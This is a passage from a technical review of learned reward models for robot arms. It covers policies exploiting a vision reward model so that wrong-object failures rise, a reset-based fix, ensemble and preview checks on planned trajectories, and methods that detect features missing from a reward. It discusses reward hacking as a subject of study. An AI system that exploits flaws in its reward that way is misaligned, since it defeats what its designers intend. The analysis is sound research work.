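This has the same form as noisy rationality, except that it divides by β instead of multiplying by it, so a small β now means strong optimisation. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 for all attempts, so weak optimisation should make both successes and wrong-object failures more common.

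As a rough calculation, if each attempt gets the average score for its type, failures other than wrong-object ones score about .18. With β = 1, successes then rise from 17.2% to about 23% and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to about 18%, while other failures fall from 68.7% to about 58%.

Before any tuning, an engineer can run the original policy a few hundred times, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, tuning will probably make them more common. On the drawer task, they could replace any attempt.

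A second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby, needed a different comparison. The original policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack mostly took the place of a correct one, and Luo and colleagues compared those two outcomes. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. In that arrangement wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared. The check was right in all nine studies across the two tasks, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

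#### Putting the other objects back

Their fix removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images instead. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if the arm achieved nothing, and the average score for attempts that failed by moving the wrong object falls from 0.61 to 0.19.

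Tuning on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as tuning on the true signal. On the real arm, policies tuned this way in simulation had a wrong-object rate of 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and there were no more wrong stacks.

Re-rendering the images without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. Giving no reward whenever another object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers. The fix needs a simulator that can reset objects, but it doesn't need labels.

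#### What carries over to a planner

CriticHack tunes a policy, which produces a spread of behaviour, rather than solving for a single trajectory, so its failure rates don't predict how often a planner like Mehta and Losey's would choose a bad motion. Robometer also differs from Mehta and Losey's networks in scoring images rather than positions. CriticHack's main experiments cover only two tasks, and its real-arm trials cover only the drawer.

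The way the error goes unnoticed does carry over, because it depends on the reward model and not on the optimisation method. A planner may even be more vulnerable, because it takes only the highest-scoring motion it finds, which corresponds to a β close to zero. It will therefore choose the wrong motion even if the reward model scores that motion only slightly higher than the right one.

In a restricted version of their experiment, Luo and colleagues froze a policy and let the software learn only which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it, which is similar to choosing from a fixed pool of motions. In two runs with one of their training methods, the software settled on the highest-scoring sequences. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

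For a planner, the useful question is therefore whether any wrong motion scores above the best right one. Comparing averages isn't enough.

### Checks on a planned trajectory

An engineer can score the planned trajectory with each network separately before the arm moves. Suppose three networks give one path −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9, and another path +0.6, −1.2 and −1.2. The second path has the higher average, −0.6 against −0.8, but only because one network scores it highly. McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment supports averaging as a defence against such peaks, but in this example an optimiser using the average would still choose the suspicious path.

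A planner can go further and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

cautious score = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.85, so any k above about 0.26 makes the planner choose the first path, as would taking the lowest of the three scores. Luo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Coste and colleagues on using ensembles for this kind of conservative optimisation, but they didn't try it themselves. McKinney and colleagues tested only the average, and Mehta and Losey's planner uses the sum. The case for a penalty in trajectory planning is therefore mainly theoretical. A penalty would also lower the scores of good motions that the person hasn't taught yet, because the networks will often disagree about them. It doesn't help with errors that all the networks share.

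Another option is to keep the plan close to motions the person has taught, where the reward model has data. Tien and colleagues similarly penalised robots for straying from the training data, using another network to measure how far they had strayed. Performance got worse because the robots exploited that network too. A planner could avoid this with a hard constraint that isn't learned, such as keeping every waypoint within 15 cm of a demonstration.

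However, Luo and colleagues' results suggest that distance alone isn't a good guide. Tuning on Robometer took the policy about as far from its starting point as tuning on rewards that caused no problem, and wrong-object failures increased with distance at every checkpoint. Staying closer would have reduced these failures but wouldn't have corrected the reward. In the moved-laptop example, the taught path itself goes over the laptop.

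The engineer can also test the reward model on states it was not taught. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tested a network trained to reward an agent for reaching a goal square. When they removed the goal from the image, the network gave almost the full reward. It had learned to reward any image with no visible goal, which matched the training data because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. For the cup, the engineer could move the laptop in the data and check whether the low-scoring area moves with it, which takes seconds and doesn't involve the arm.

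An error in the reward isn't always harmful, though. In a new world with two goals, Michaud and colleagues' network gave quite different scores from the true reward, yet an agent trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Testing edited states shows where the reward is wrong, but the engineer still has to solve for the trajectory to find out whether the error matters.

The most direct check is to show the person that trajectory in simulation before the robot moves. Tien and colleagues' feeding network was right on 97.6% of comparisons, but anyone watching would have seen the spoon go behind the head of the person being fed. A preview would also reveal a cup passing over a laptop that has moved, even when all three networks agree on the path and it closely follows a demonstration. None of these experiments measured how reliably people notice less obvious problems,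 such as a cup tilted slightly too far.

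## Testing the reward on an objective the robot was not taught

The previous section's checks look for mistakes about things the person has already taught. A new objective is a harder test, because no lesson covered it. Suppose the cup robot has learned the first section's reward exactly and plans to pass the laptop at h = 0.3. A colleague then sits down at (0.5, 0.5), on the same side of the laptop, and wants 0.4 m of room. If that matters as much as the laptop does, the true reward gains a second penalty with the same weight:

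true reward = −(0.5 + 2h²) − 1.2 · max(0, 0.4 − |h|) − 1.2 · max(0, 0.4 − |0.5 − h|)

The old plan passes 0.2 m from the colleague, and the penalty of 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 lowers its score from −0.80 to −1.04. The path at h = −0.3 passes on the other side of the laptop, 0.8 m from the colleague, and still scores −0.80. The old plan's regret is therefore 0.24, more than the 0.18 of the robot that had no laptop feature.

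Even if the person teaches the robot about the colleague and the learned reward becomes exactly right, the robot can still choose a bad path. Between h = 0.1 and h = 0.4, each centimetre away from the colleague is a centimetre closer to the laptop, so the two penalties always add up to 0.36 and only the movement cost changes. A solver that starts from the old plan and improves the reward in small steps moves the cup inwards to reduce movement. It stops at h = 0.1, where the cup leaves the colleague's circle, because moving further in would increase the laptop penalty without reducing the colleague penalty. That path scores −0.88, a regret of 0.08.

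The old reward added 0.24 to the robot's regret, and the solver added 0.08 even with a perfect reward. The solver's share calls for more starting paths, but the robot still has to be taught about the colleague to reduce the rest. A test that reports a single regret figure doesn't show which source of regret to fix.

The test can also miss a flaw in the reward by chance. The old reward gave h = 0.3 and h = −0.3 the same score. If the robot had happened to plan for −0.3, the reward would have passed the test with zero regret after the colleague arrived, even though it ignores people.

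### Learning a task from six inputs

Mehta and Losey tested their method in four experiments. The first two mainly measured how well it learns a task from scratch, and the other two compared it with methods that rely on a list of features, both when the list was complete and when some features were missing.

The first experiment is the one that showed the benefit of mixing kinds of teaching. The 15 simulated people wanted the arm to carry coffee to a goal, close to the table in one task and without passing over a laptop in the other. Each person gave six inputs to each of eleven algorithms. Seven were versions of Mehta and Losey's own method that used different kinds of teaching. Three others also learn without features:

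- Behaviour cloning copies the person's actions directly, without learning a reward. It received six demonstrations.
- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learns a reward, optimises it and compares the resulting motions with the person's. It also received six demonstrations.
- A method developed for Atari video games imitates two demonstrations, then learns a reward from four preferences and optimises it by reinforcement learning.

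The eleventh was Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice method, which started with every relevant feature and received two inputs of each kind.

The network that learned from all three kinds of teaching had significantly lower regret than the three other feature-free methods (p < .05). Its regret did not differ significantly from that of the method with all the features (p = .548).

Mehta and Losey conclude that a network learning from scratch can do as well as a method that knows every feature. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test with 15 simulated people, which could easily miss a modest difference. In their fourth experiment, with 500 simulated people, a method with a complete list of features outperformed the network.

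The comparison with behaviour cloning also doesn't separate the effect of the learning method from that of the teaching it received. When both learned only from six demonstrations, behaviour cloning had lower regret than the network. Much of the network's advantage therefore seems to come from also being able to use corrections and rankings.

### The user study

The second experiment used 15 people from the university campus and a real seven-joint arm. Mehta and Losey split them into three groups of five and gave each group a different task: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the user, or scooping with a cup and pouring at the goal. Each person taught their task to the three-way version of the network and to the three feature-free competitors, and the order of the four methods varied between people. Each method started from scratch and received six inputs.

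Because the researchers assigned the tasks, they could measure regret against an ideal version of each one. Participants also rated the methods on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Network against behaviour cloning | Network against AIRL | Network against the Atari method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, table and pouring tasks | No significant advantage reported | Lower | Lower |
| Regret, keeping away from the user | Lower | Lower | Lower |
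| "The robot learned the task" | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| "I would use this method again" | No significant difference | Higher | Higher |
| Ease of teaching | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Liking several kinds of teaching | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The regret comparisons for each task rest on only five people. Mehta and Losey also point out that speed may explain why people were less keen to use two of the methods again, since those were the two slower ones.

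The last two rows are a little disappointing for a method whose selling point is that people can teach it in several ways. Participants didn't find it easier to teach than the other methods, and they didn't say they enjoyed the variety. They could also have corrected parts of the motion under behaviour cloning and AIRL, but after two demonstrations those robots were so far from doing the task that participants kept demonstrating the whole motion.

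The study supports the claim that a robot can learn an assigned task from six inputs from real people. It doesn't test missing features, because none of the four methods had a list of features.

### Taking features away

The third experiment tested missing features. Ten simulated people taught a real six-joint arm to reach a goal while staying close to the table, avoiding a laptop or holding a cup upright. Each task had two relevant features, distance to the goal and one describing how the arm should get there.

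Mehta and Losey compared the network with two methods. Coactive assumes that its list of features is complete and learns only their weights. FERL, from Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' paper on learning features, first learns any missing feature from special demonstrations and then learns weights as Coactive does. Each method received one demonstration of the task and 19 corrections. The network also received any features the robot already knew.

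The table gives the network's regret after all 20 inputs, compared with the other two methods.

| What the robot knew | Close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | No significant difference | Similar to Coactive, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| Distance to the goal only | Similar to Coactive (p = .074), better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
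| Neither feature | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The methods with a feature list have an advantage in the top row, because a robot that already has both features has to learn only two weights, while the network has to learn from 20 inputs that these two features matter more than the rest of the state.

The middle row is the most informative. Coactive had access only to the distance to the goal, so it treated every correction as evidence about the goal. If a person pushed the arm away from the laptop, Coactive could not learn that the laptop was the reason. The network could, because its input is the raw state.

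The comparison with Coactive in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks. With no features, Coactive's weighted sum gives every motion the same score, so any method that learns anything should beat it.

FERL's poor results are more surprising because the simulated people gave it 10 additional demonstrations for each missing feature, which Mehta and Losey did not count among the 20 inputs. However, when they discuss the results, they describe FERL as learning the missing feature from its first four interactions, which doesn't fit that procedure. A feature learned from four examples would probably be much cruder than one learned from 10.

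The top row also suggests how much chance affects these results. When no feature is missing, FERL has nothing extra to learn and should work almost exactly like Coactive. Yet on the laptop task, the network was significantly worse than FERL but not significantly worse than Coactive (p = .117). With ten simulated people, one entry in the table going the other way wouldn't be surprising, so the overall pattern across the nine entries is much better evidence than any one of them.

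### When more answers make the robot worse

The fourth experiment, which also tested information gain, used 500 simulated people. Each person's true reward was a randomly weighted sum of three features: distance to a bowl, height above the table and distance to a ball. The comparison method was DemPref, which needs a fixed list of features.

With all three features, DemPref had lower regret than the network, whether the network chose its questions by information gain or at random. Mehta and Losey then removed one feature at a time and averaged the results. With two of the three features, DemPref had higher regret than the network, and its regret rose as it received more answers. The network worked from the raw state throughout, without any of the features.

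The cup example shows how truthful answers can do this. Suppose the colleague is still sitting at (0.5, 0.5), and the robot has features for movement and the laptop but none for people. It has the correct laptop weight of 1.2 from earlier teaching and happens to plan the best path, h = −0.3. The robot asks whether the person prefers h = 0, straight over the laptop, or h = 0.3, close to the colleague. The true scores are −0.98 and −1.04, so the person picks h = 0.

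A robot without a people feature can explain this choice only by a low laptop weight. Going straight lowers the movement penalty by 0.18 and raises the laptop penalty by 0.3 times the laptop weight, so the choice makes sense only if that weight is below 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. If the robot takes the answer at face value, it cuts the laptop weight by at least half. Its best path then moves from h = −0.3 to h = −0.15 or closer to 0, and its regret rises from 0 to at least 0.045.

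A noisily rational robot would allow that the answer might be a mistake and lower the weight by less. More answers of the same kind would keep lowering it, though, because the person isn't making mistakes. The network avoids this particular problem because it can learn to penalise being near the colleague.

DemPref's win with all the features also came in conditions that suited it, because the simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of exactly the features on its list, as DemPref assumes. A complete list isn't enough if a person's reward isn't a weighted sum of those features. For example, someone may care about the laptop only when the cup is full, which a weighted sum of distance to the laptop and fullness can't express.

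### Which methods knew the goal

In the user study, participants marked the goal, which Mehta and Losey's planner could use as a hard constraint. Mehta and Losey don't state whether the competing methods also received it.

The planner always finished in the goal region, while the other methods produced noisy, inconsistent motions. But a planner that can't end anywhere else would finish there even if its learned reward were poor. Behaviour cloning has to learn where to stop from its examples. If it wasn't given the goal, some of its regret came from missing information rather than worse learning.

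The same question applies to the third experiment, where the only two things to learn are to reach the goal and how to travel there. In the bottom row of the table, a network with a fixed goal would need to learn only how to travel, while Coactive would need to learn both. If the network also had no fixed goal, its result is more impressive than it looks, because it learned both from 20 inputs.

The middle row suffers less from this problem, because every method there was given the distance to the goal and so could learn to go there. This row is therefore the best evidence that the network copes with a missing feature. The fourth experiment also supports this, since its missing features included the height of the arm and the distance to a ball, which have nothing to do with the goal.

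A fair comparison would give the goal to every method or to none. Reporting each motion's final distance from the goal separately from the regret due to its path would also help.

### Adapting to a new objective or transferring to it

A robot can cope with a new objective by adapting, which means learning the objective from new lessons, or by transferring what it already knows, which means behaving well without new lessons. Mehta and Losey's experiments show that their network can adapt. In all four experiments, the network started from scratch and the teacher taught it the same objective that the test measured. The objectives were "new" in the sense that nobody had listed the right features beforehand.

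None of the experiments trained a reward on one objective and then tested it on another without further teaching. The cup robot at the start of this section would fail that test no matter how well it had learned the objective it was taught.

Adapting is still useful. If a person can teach the arm about the colleague with a few pushes in ten minutes, a failure before then may be acceptable, provided the hard constraints keep everyone safe. But an engineer who needs the arm to behave well the first time someone sits down can't rely on these results.

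The results also provide little evidence about less cooperative teachers, since three of the four experiments used simulated people whose rewards depended on only two or three features. A real person's wish may involve several objects and change with the context, and the person may take a while to notice what is bothering them.

The methods used for comparison are also fairly old. Mehta and Losey published the journal version in August 2024, so they didn't compare their network with the 2025 and 2026 methods for asking about unclear features, which might have narrowed the gap.

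### Extra features, missing features and changed limits

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, September 2026) tests several of these points in simulation for assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which help people walk. The robot chooses the device's settings, which affect the person's body, and the person cares about those effects, not the settings themselves.

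The robot therefore learns a forward model, which predicts the effects of each setting for this particular person, and a reward over those effects. To learn the reward, it lets the person try one setting after another and say which of the last two was better. It then chooses the setting with the highest expected reward under both models, without further trials.

Park and Collins's standard test used 30 simulated users, each with eight settings and eight effects. They also ran a version with ten effects in which the robot's list of effects was wrong. Leaving out effects that mattered to the user sharply increased the robot's errors in predicting which of two options the user would prefer. Including effects that didn't matter caused only modest harm. They suggest keeping any feature that is moderately likely to matter, but not indiscriminately adding measurements that there is little reason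 to include.

This agrees with Mehta and Losey's result on missing features, although their setting and learning method were different. The finding on extra features fits less well with Tien and colleagues' experiments in the previous section, where removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot. There are at least two possible reasons for the difference. Tien and colleagues' irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, were correlated with the reward during training, so training could lead the network to use them. They also measured what the robot did after optimising the learned reward, while Park and Collins measured prediction errors on pairs of options. Until someone tests extra features with an optimiser in Park and Collins's setting, the idea that extra features do little harm is a reasonable guide for choosing a feature list, but not a guarantee.

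Park and Collins also tested a weighted sum of a complete list of effects on simulated users whose rewards were nonlinear, meaning the value of one effect could depend on another. The weighted sum levelled off with more than 10% of its predictions wrong, while a flexible reward model using the same effects kept improving with more comparisons. A complete list worked well in Mehta and Losey's fourth experiment, but the true reward there was also a weighted sum, so the result may not hold for other kinds of reward.

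#### The same reward under 210 sets of limits

Park and Collins also measured whether a learned reward still works when the limits change. After 1,000 comparisons, they froze both models and restricted four of the eight settings to the low, middle or high third of their range. They used three patterns of ranges for each of the 70 ways to choose four settings out of eight, giving 210 sets of limits. The robot then chose the best settings within each set of limits without asking the user anything.

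They compared their own method of choosing which settings the user tries during teaching, Boundary Lookahead, with random choice and with information gain, the measure that Mehta and Losey use. Boundary Lookahead chooses the trial that should most reduce the robot's uncertainty about a whole group of settings that might be better or worse than the current one.

With the original limits, information gain and Boundary Lookahead led to about equally good final settings. Under the 210 changed sets of limits, Boundary Lookahead had the lowest regret, a difference that testing only the original limits would have missed. Information gain had taught the robot enough to find the best setting overall, but less than Boundary Lookahead had about which setting to choose when that one was unavailable.

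The cup example shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose a wall stops the cup from going round the far side of the laptop, so h can't be negative. The best path then has h = 0.1 and scores −0.88. The table gives the regret of three robots that differ only in what they have learned about the colleague, assuming the solver always finds the highest-scoring path.

| Learned weight on the colleague's space | Regret without the wall | Regret with the wall |
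|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0 (no feature for people) | 0 or 0.24, depending on the side | 0.16 |

Without the wall, a robot with half the correct weight performs perfectly, because any weight at all is enough to make it go round the other side. With the wall, it has to balance the colleague's space against the laptop's, and it passes at h = 0.15 instead of 0.1. Changing the limits therefore reveals errors in the reward that don't show up in the original scene.

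Park and Collins's test changes the limits but keeps the user's reward the same. It therefore tests transfer, which Mehta and Losey's experiments don't, but it doesn't test a new objective. It also used only simulated users, from four families, with rewards that ran from 0 to 1. After 1,000 comparisons, the chosen setting still fell short of the best by 0.05 to 0.09 on average across the four families. At the two minutes per comparison that Park and Collins assume, 1,000 comparisons would take more than 33 hours.

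The difficulty of the test questions also changes the result a great deal. Boundary Lookahead needed about 413 comparisons to reduce its prediction errors to 10% on a balanced mix of easy and hard pairs, and about 50 on a set that left out the closest pairs. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the smaller one would make the method look eight times more efficient.

### A test protocol

The following protocol combines the useful parts of these experiments. An engineer can run the first nine steps in simulation, where the true reward is known.

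1. Simulate at least 30 people, as Park and Collins did, and give each one a true reward with random weights. Include one feature that is missing from the robot's list. Give some of the people rewards that aren't weighted sums, such as a laptop penalty that applies only when the cup is full. Otherwise the test will favour whichever method assumes the right shape.

2. Make the simulated people fallible in a realistic way. People confuse two motions more often when the motions are nearly as good as each other. Park and Collins's users chose the worse option 24% of the time when the true scores differed by 0.02, and 0.2% of the time when they differed by 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1.

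3. Teach the old objective to every method and save the learned rewards. Merker and colleagues do something similar in a study with a real arm. They combine the demonstrations that each participant gives about a neglected feature with a fixed set of earlier ones, so the robot doesn't start from nothing.

4. Add the new objective, for example by seating the colleague at the table, and measure regret before any further teaching. This gives the result for transfer. Then teach the new objective one input at a time and measure regret after each input, which gives the result for adaptation. Finally, remove the colleague and measure again. As the DemPref example showed, lessons about a missing feature can damage what the robot already knew about the laptop.

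5. Repeat step 4 with a complete list of features, with each feature missing in turn, and with an irrelevant feature added. A method that does well only when one particular feature is missing may have been lucky with that feature.

6. Give every method the same goal, the same hard constraints and the same number of inputs. Count all the teaching, including any extra demonstrations of a missing feature, and record how long it takes. A method that needs ten additional demonstrations may still be the better choice, but the comparison should show their cost.

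7. Measure the reward's loss and the solver's loss separately. For the reward, prepare a large pool of trajectories that every method shares, let each learned reward pick its favourite, and compare that favourite with the best trajectory in the pool. Park and Collins used a pool of 50,000 options for this purpose. For the solver, run it on the true reward from the starting paths it would use in practice. In the cup example with the colleague, starting only from the old plan gives a solver regret of 0.08, and adding a start on the other side of the laptop brings it to zero.

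8. Solve again under several different sets of limits without teaching the robot anything more. Block one side of an obstacle, narrow the workspace or lower the maximum speed. For each set, measure regret against the best trajectory that still satisfies the limits, because no reward can make the robot take a path that a wall blocks.

9. Repeat the whole test with teachers who are worse than the method assumes. Mehta (2025), in *Robot See, Robot Do*, a doctoral dissertation, describes such a test for a later learning method. The method prepared for teachers with a certain amount of random error, then learned from 100 simulated people whose noise, bias and likely objectives differed from what it expected. For the cup robot, a biased teacher might always stop short of the goal, or always pass the laptop too closely.

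10. Test with real people after the simulated tests, starting with a robot that already performs the old task. Show them unfamiliar motions in simulation first. Merker and colleagues did this in a study that asked people to compare motions, because running arbitrary trajectories on the arm is unsafe. A safety filter would have removed the bad motions, leaving the robot to learn only from acceptable ones, and rewards trained that way tend to score unacceptable behaviour too highly.

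The true reward is unknown in step 10, so the test needs another measure. An engineer can ask each participant to choose between the robot's final motion, the old plan and their own demonstration, without telling them which is which. Everyone should try every method, in a varied order, as in Mehta and Losey's study. The waits should be equally long, or at least reported, because people may mark a method down for being slow when the question is about its motions. Time spent correcting the robot is another useful measure. Mehta recorded it alongside regret when 12 people taught an arm three tasks.

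The unit of analysis should be the person. If 30 simulated people each face 210 sets of limits, there are 6,300 regrets but only 30 independent results, because each person's regrets all come from the same learned reward. Park and Collins averaged the 210 regrets for each person and compared methods across the 30 averages. Testing all 6,300 as if they were independent would make small differences look far more certain than they are.

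An engineer can make the figures easier to read by dividing a method's average regret by the old plan's average regret. A result of 1 means the new lessons achieved nothing, and 0 means the robot now behaves perfectly. In the cup example, the corrected reward with a solver started from the old plan gets 0.08/0.24, so a third of the regret remains. Averaging over people should come before dividing, because the old plan will already be the best one for some people, which would mean dividing by zero.

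Claiming that one method is as good as another requires a separate check. Before the test, the engineer should decide how large a difference would matter, say a tenth of the old plan's regret. The plausible range for the true difference then has to lie entirely within that margin. By this standard, Mehta and Losey's p = .548 doesn't show that the network matches a method with all the features. The difference may be negligible, or 15 simulated people may have been too few to detect it.

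## Detecting that a person wants something the reward leaves out

A robot whose reward lacks a feature can get worse the more a person teaches it, as DemPref did in Mehta and Losey's fourth experiment. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe how this happens when someone corrects a moving arm. The arm carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes the arm away. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance to people. The push also lowers the cup a little, so the robot infers that the person wants it nearer the table and carries it lower for the rest of the task.

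Robots usually learn from a push with the rule that Avaei and colleagues used for demonstrations, which shifts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. The rule attributes every push to features on the robot's list, so it changes their weights even when the person pushed for some other reason. Bobu and colleagues call this unintended learning. Keeping a belief over many possible weights doesn't prevent it, because the belief can show which weights explain the push best, but even those may explain it badly.

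*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) deals with a milder version of the problem, in which people push imprecisely and disturb features they meant to leave alone. The method assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment and updates only that feature's weight. This helps when the robot's features include the person's real reason for pushing. If they don't, the robot still attributes the push to one of the features it has.

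### Asking whether any explanation fits

Bobu and colleagues' remedy reuses β, the number that sets how reliable the person is in the noisy-rationality formula. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights, and read a low value as a sign that the robot can't explain what the person did. Bobu and colleagues call this the robot's situational confidence. For a demonstration ξ, the belief covers pairs of weights θ and reliability β:

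new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(ξ given θ and β) × old belief in (θ, β)

Suppose the cup is empty, so the person doesn't care about the laptop. A colleague sits at (0.5, −0.5), and the person swings the cup out to h = 0.5 to stay well clear of them. The robot's reward has terms for movement and the laptop, but none for people. The robot assigns equal probability to two laptop weights, 0 and 1.2. It compares the demonstration with the six paths in the first section's table, which run from h = 0 to h = 0.5.

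With β fixed at 10, a person with a laptop weight of 1.2 would choose h = 0.5 about 4% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0 would choose it 0.3% of the time. Neither weight explains the choice well, but 1.2 explains it much better than 0, so the robot assigns a 94% probability to 1.2.

Suppose the robot also allows that β might be 0, meaning that the demonstration looks random when judged only by the robot's features. A random choice among six paths gives h = 0.5 one time in six.

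| Laptop weight | β | Chance of demonstrating h = 0.5 | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.3% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 1.2 | 10 | 4.0% | 25% | 10.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 16.7% | 25% | 44.3% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 16.7% | 25% | 44.3% |

The robot is now 89% sure that neither weight explains the demonstration, and its belief in a weight of 1.2 has risen only from 50% to 55%. After three such demonstrations, the robot with a fixed β would be 99.97% sure of the wrong weight, while the other robot's belief in that weight would be back at about 50%.

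The difference affects the motion. If each robot plans with its average weight, the best paths for the one with a fixed β are h = 0.28 and its mirror image, h = −0.28, which takes the cup within 0.22 m of the colleague. The more careful robot's equivalent path, h = −0.16, stays 0.34 m away.

Caution slows ordinary learning. If the person does care about the laptop and demonstrates h = 0.3, the robot with a fixed β is 82% sure that the weight is 1.2 after one demonstration, while the cautious robot is only 66% sure. After three demonstrations, they are 99% and 86% sure.

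In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 and 1,500 sample trajectories for comparison. If the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant, or discard the input and carry on. Discarding it may suit an arm that receives only occasional pushes.

### Judging a push by its effort

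The full calculation is too slow to run while a person is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was. The robot works out how the push changed its known features, then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of directions in which a push can act, and λ is the weight on effort. The idea is that people don't waste effort, so someone who wanted the cup lower would push it down.

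As a simplified example with two directions and λ = 1, suppose the person pushes down with 3 newtons and sideways with 4. The total force is 5 newtons, but 3 newtons straight down would have lowered the cup just as much. The estimate is 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If the person had pushed down with the same force but sideways with only 1 newton, the estimate would be 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1, so the robot should learn more about height from this second push. The real method makes the same comparison with the turning forces at the arm's seven joints.

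To find out what counts as a low estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a real arm once per motion to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during these trials. The researchers then ran the estimate with different features on the robot's list, so that the same push was explicable in one run and inexplicable in another. Estimates were significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to change (p = .0017). Inexplicable pushes still shifted the known features appreciably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a good deal that was false.

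These trials show how often each value of β̂ occurs with each type of push, from which the robot can calculate a factor p between 0 and 1 for a new push. The learning rule becomes

new weights = old weights + α · p · (features of the corrected motion − features of the planned motion)

When p is 1, this is the usual rule, and when p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

### The user study of corrections

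Bobu and colleagues then let 12 people correct a learning arm as it carried a cup to a table. Each person used two learning rules, one that always took the push at face value and one that estimated β, in random order and without knowing how either worked. There were four tasks:

| Task | What was wrong with the motion | Did the robot have the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup too high above the table | Yes |
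| 2 | Cup too high above the table | No |
| 3 | Cup at the wrong angle | Yes |
| 4 | Cup at the wrong angle | No |

Before each task, the researchers showed the participant the faulty motion and the target motion, so everyone had the same objective. In tasks 2 and 4, they also asked participants to correct any other unwanted changes.

The study measured regret as the gap between the feature values of the ideal motion and those of the robot's motion. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret (p = .001), and its weights wandered significantly less during learning (p = .0025). When the robot had the feature, the two rules didn't differ significantly in regret (p = .9991) or in wandering (p = .1584), so there was no sign that estimating β did harm.

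In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (the published p-value is .0046, but the published test statistic, F(1,7) = 9.15, corresponds to about .02). They didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is consistent with the method, which kept the robot from learning something false in tasks 2 and 4 but gave it no way to learn what the person was asking for. There were only 12 participants, and 10 of them had a technical background.

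### When a wrong explanation fits well

The method fails when a person wants something the robot has no feature for, but one of its listed features happens to explain what the person does. Bobu and colleagues found this in a separate test with demonstrations, in which twelve people guided a real arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

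| What the person tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, in 10 of 12 cases |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every set of weights |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, from a different starting point | No | In some cases low β, in others high confidence that the laptop mattered |
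| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all twelve together |

The third row is the troubling one because, from the new starting point, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit well but was wrong. Other people took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly found no good explanation for it. Varied demonstrations help, but an engineer can't count on getting them.

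The last row is a kind of false alarm. The motion that scores best on the robot's feature lowers the cup almost to the table at once, then moves it along just above the surface. People lowered it gradually, so their motions looked careless. Bobu and colleagues point out that their method can't tell a missing feature from a mistaken model of how people choose.

The problem gets worse as the reward becomes more flexible. If the reward has only a few features, many motions have no good explanation. A network that reads the whole state, like Mehta and Losey's, can explain almost any single demonstration, so β would rarely fall. Bobu and colleagues expect that only a larger and more diverse set of inputs would reveal the mistake, because no wrong explanation is likely to fit all of them.

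*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a robot that helps a person steer an arm. The robot has a short list of possible goals, estimates β for each and takes over more of the steering as its confidence grows. In one trial the arm headed for a goal that wasn't on the list. The probability the robot gave to one of the listed goals still rose quickly to 100%, because the probabilities must add up to 100% across the list. But β stayed low for every listed goal, so the robot left the person in control.

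In a simulator study with 11 people, this robot required less effort and produced smaller errors on unknown tasks than one that based its assistance on its distance from the most likely goal. It did about as well as no assistance, which is the best a robot can do before it learns the task. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very unsteady operator pursuing a known goal could look like someone pursuing a new one.

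### Features that the person barely taught

The feature may be on the list even though the demonstrations show little about how much it matters. β is less useful here because the person may have taught everything else carefully. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, assesses each feature separately. A feature's value tends to be similar in every demonstration when people attend to it and to vary when they neglect it.

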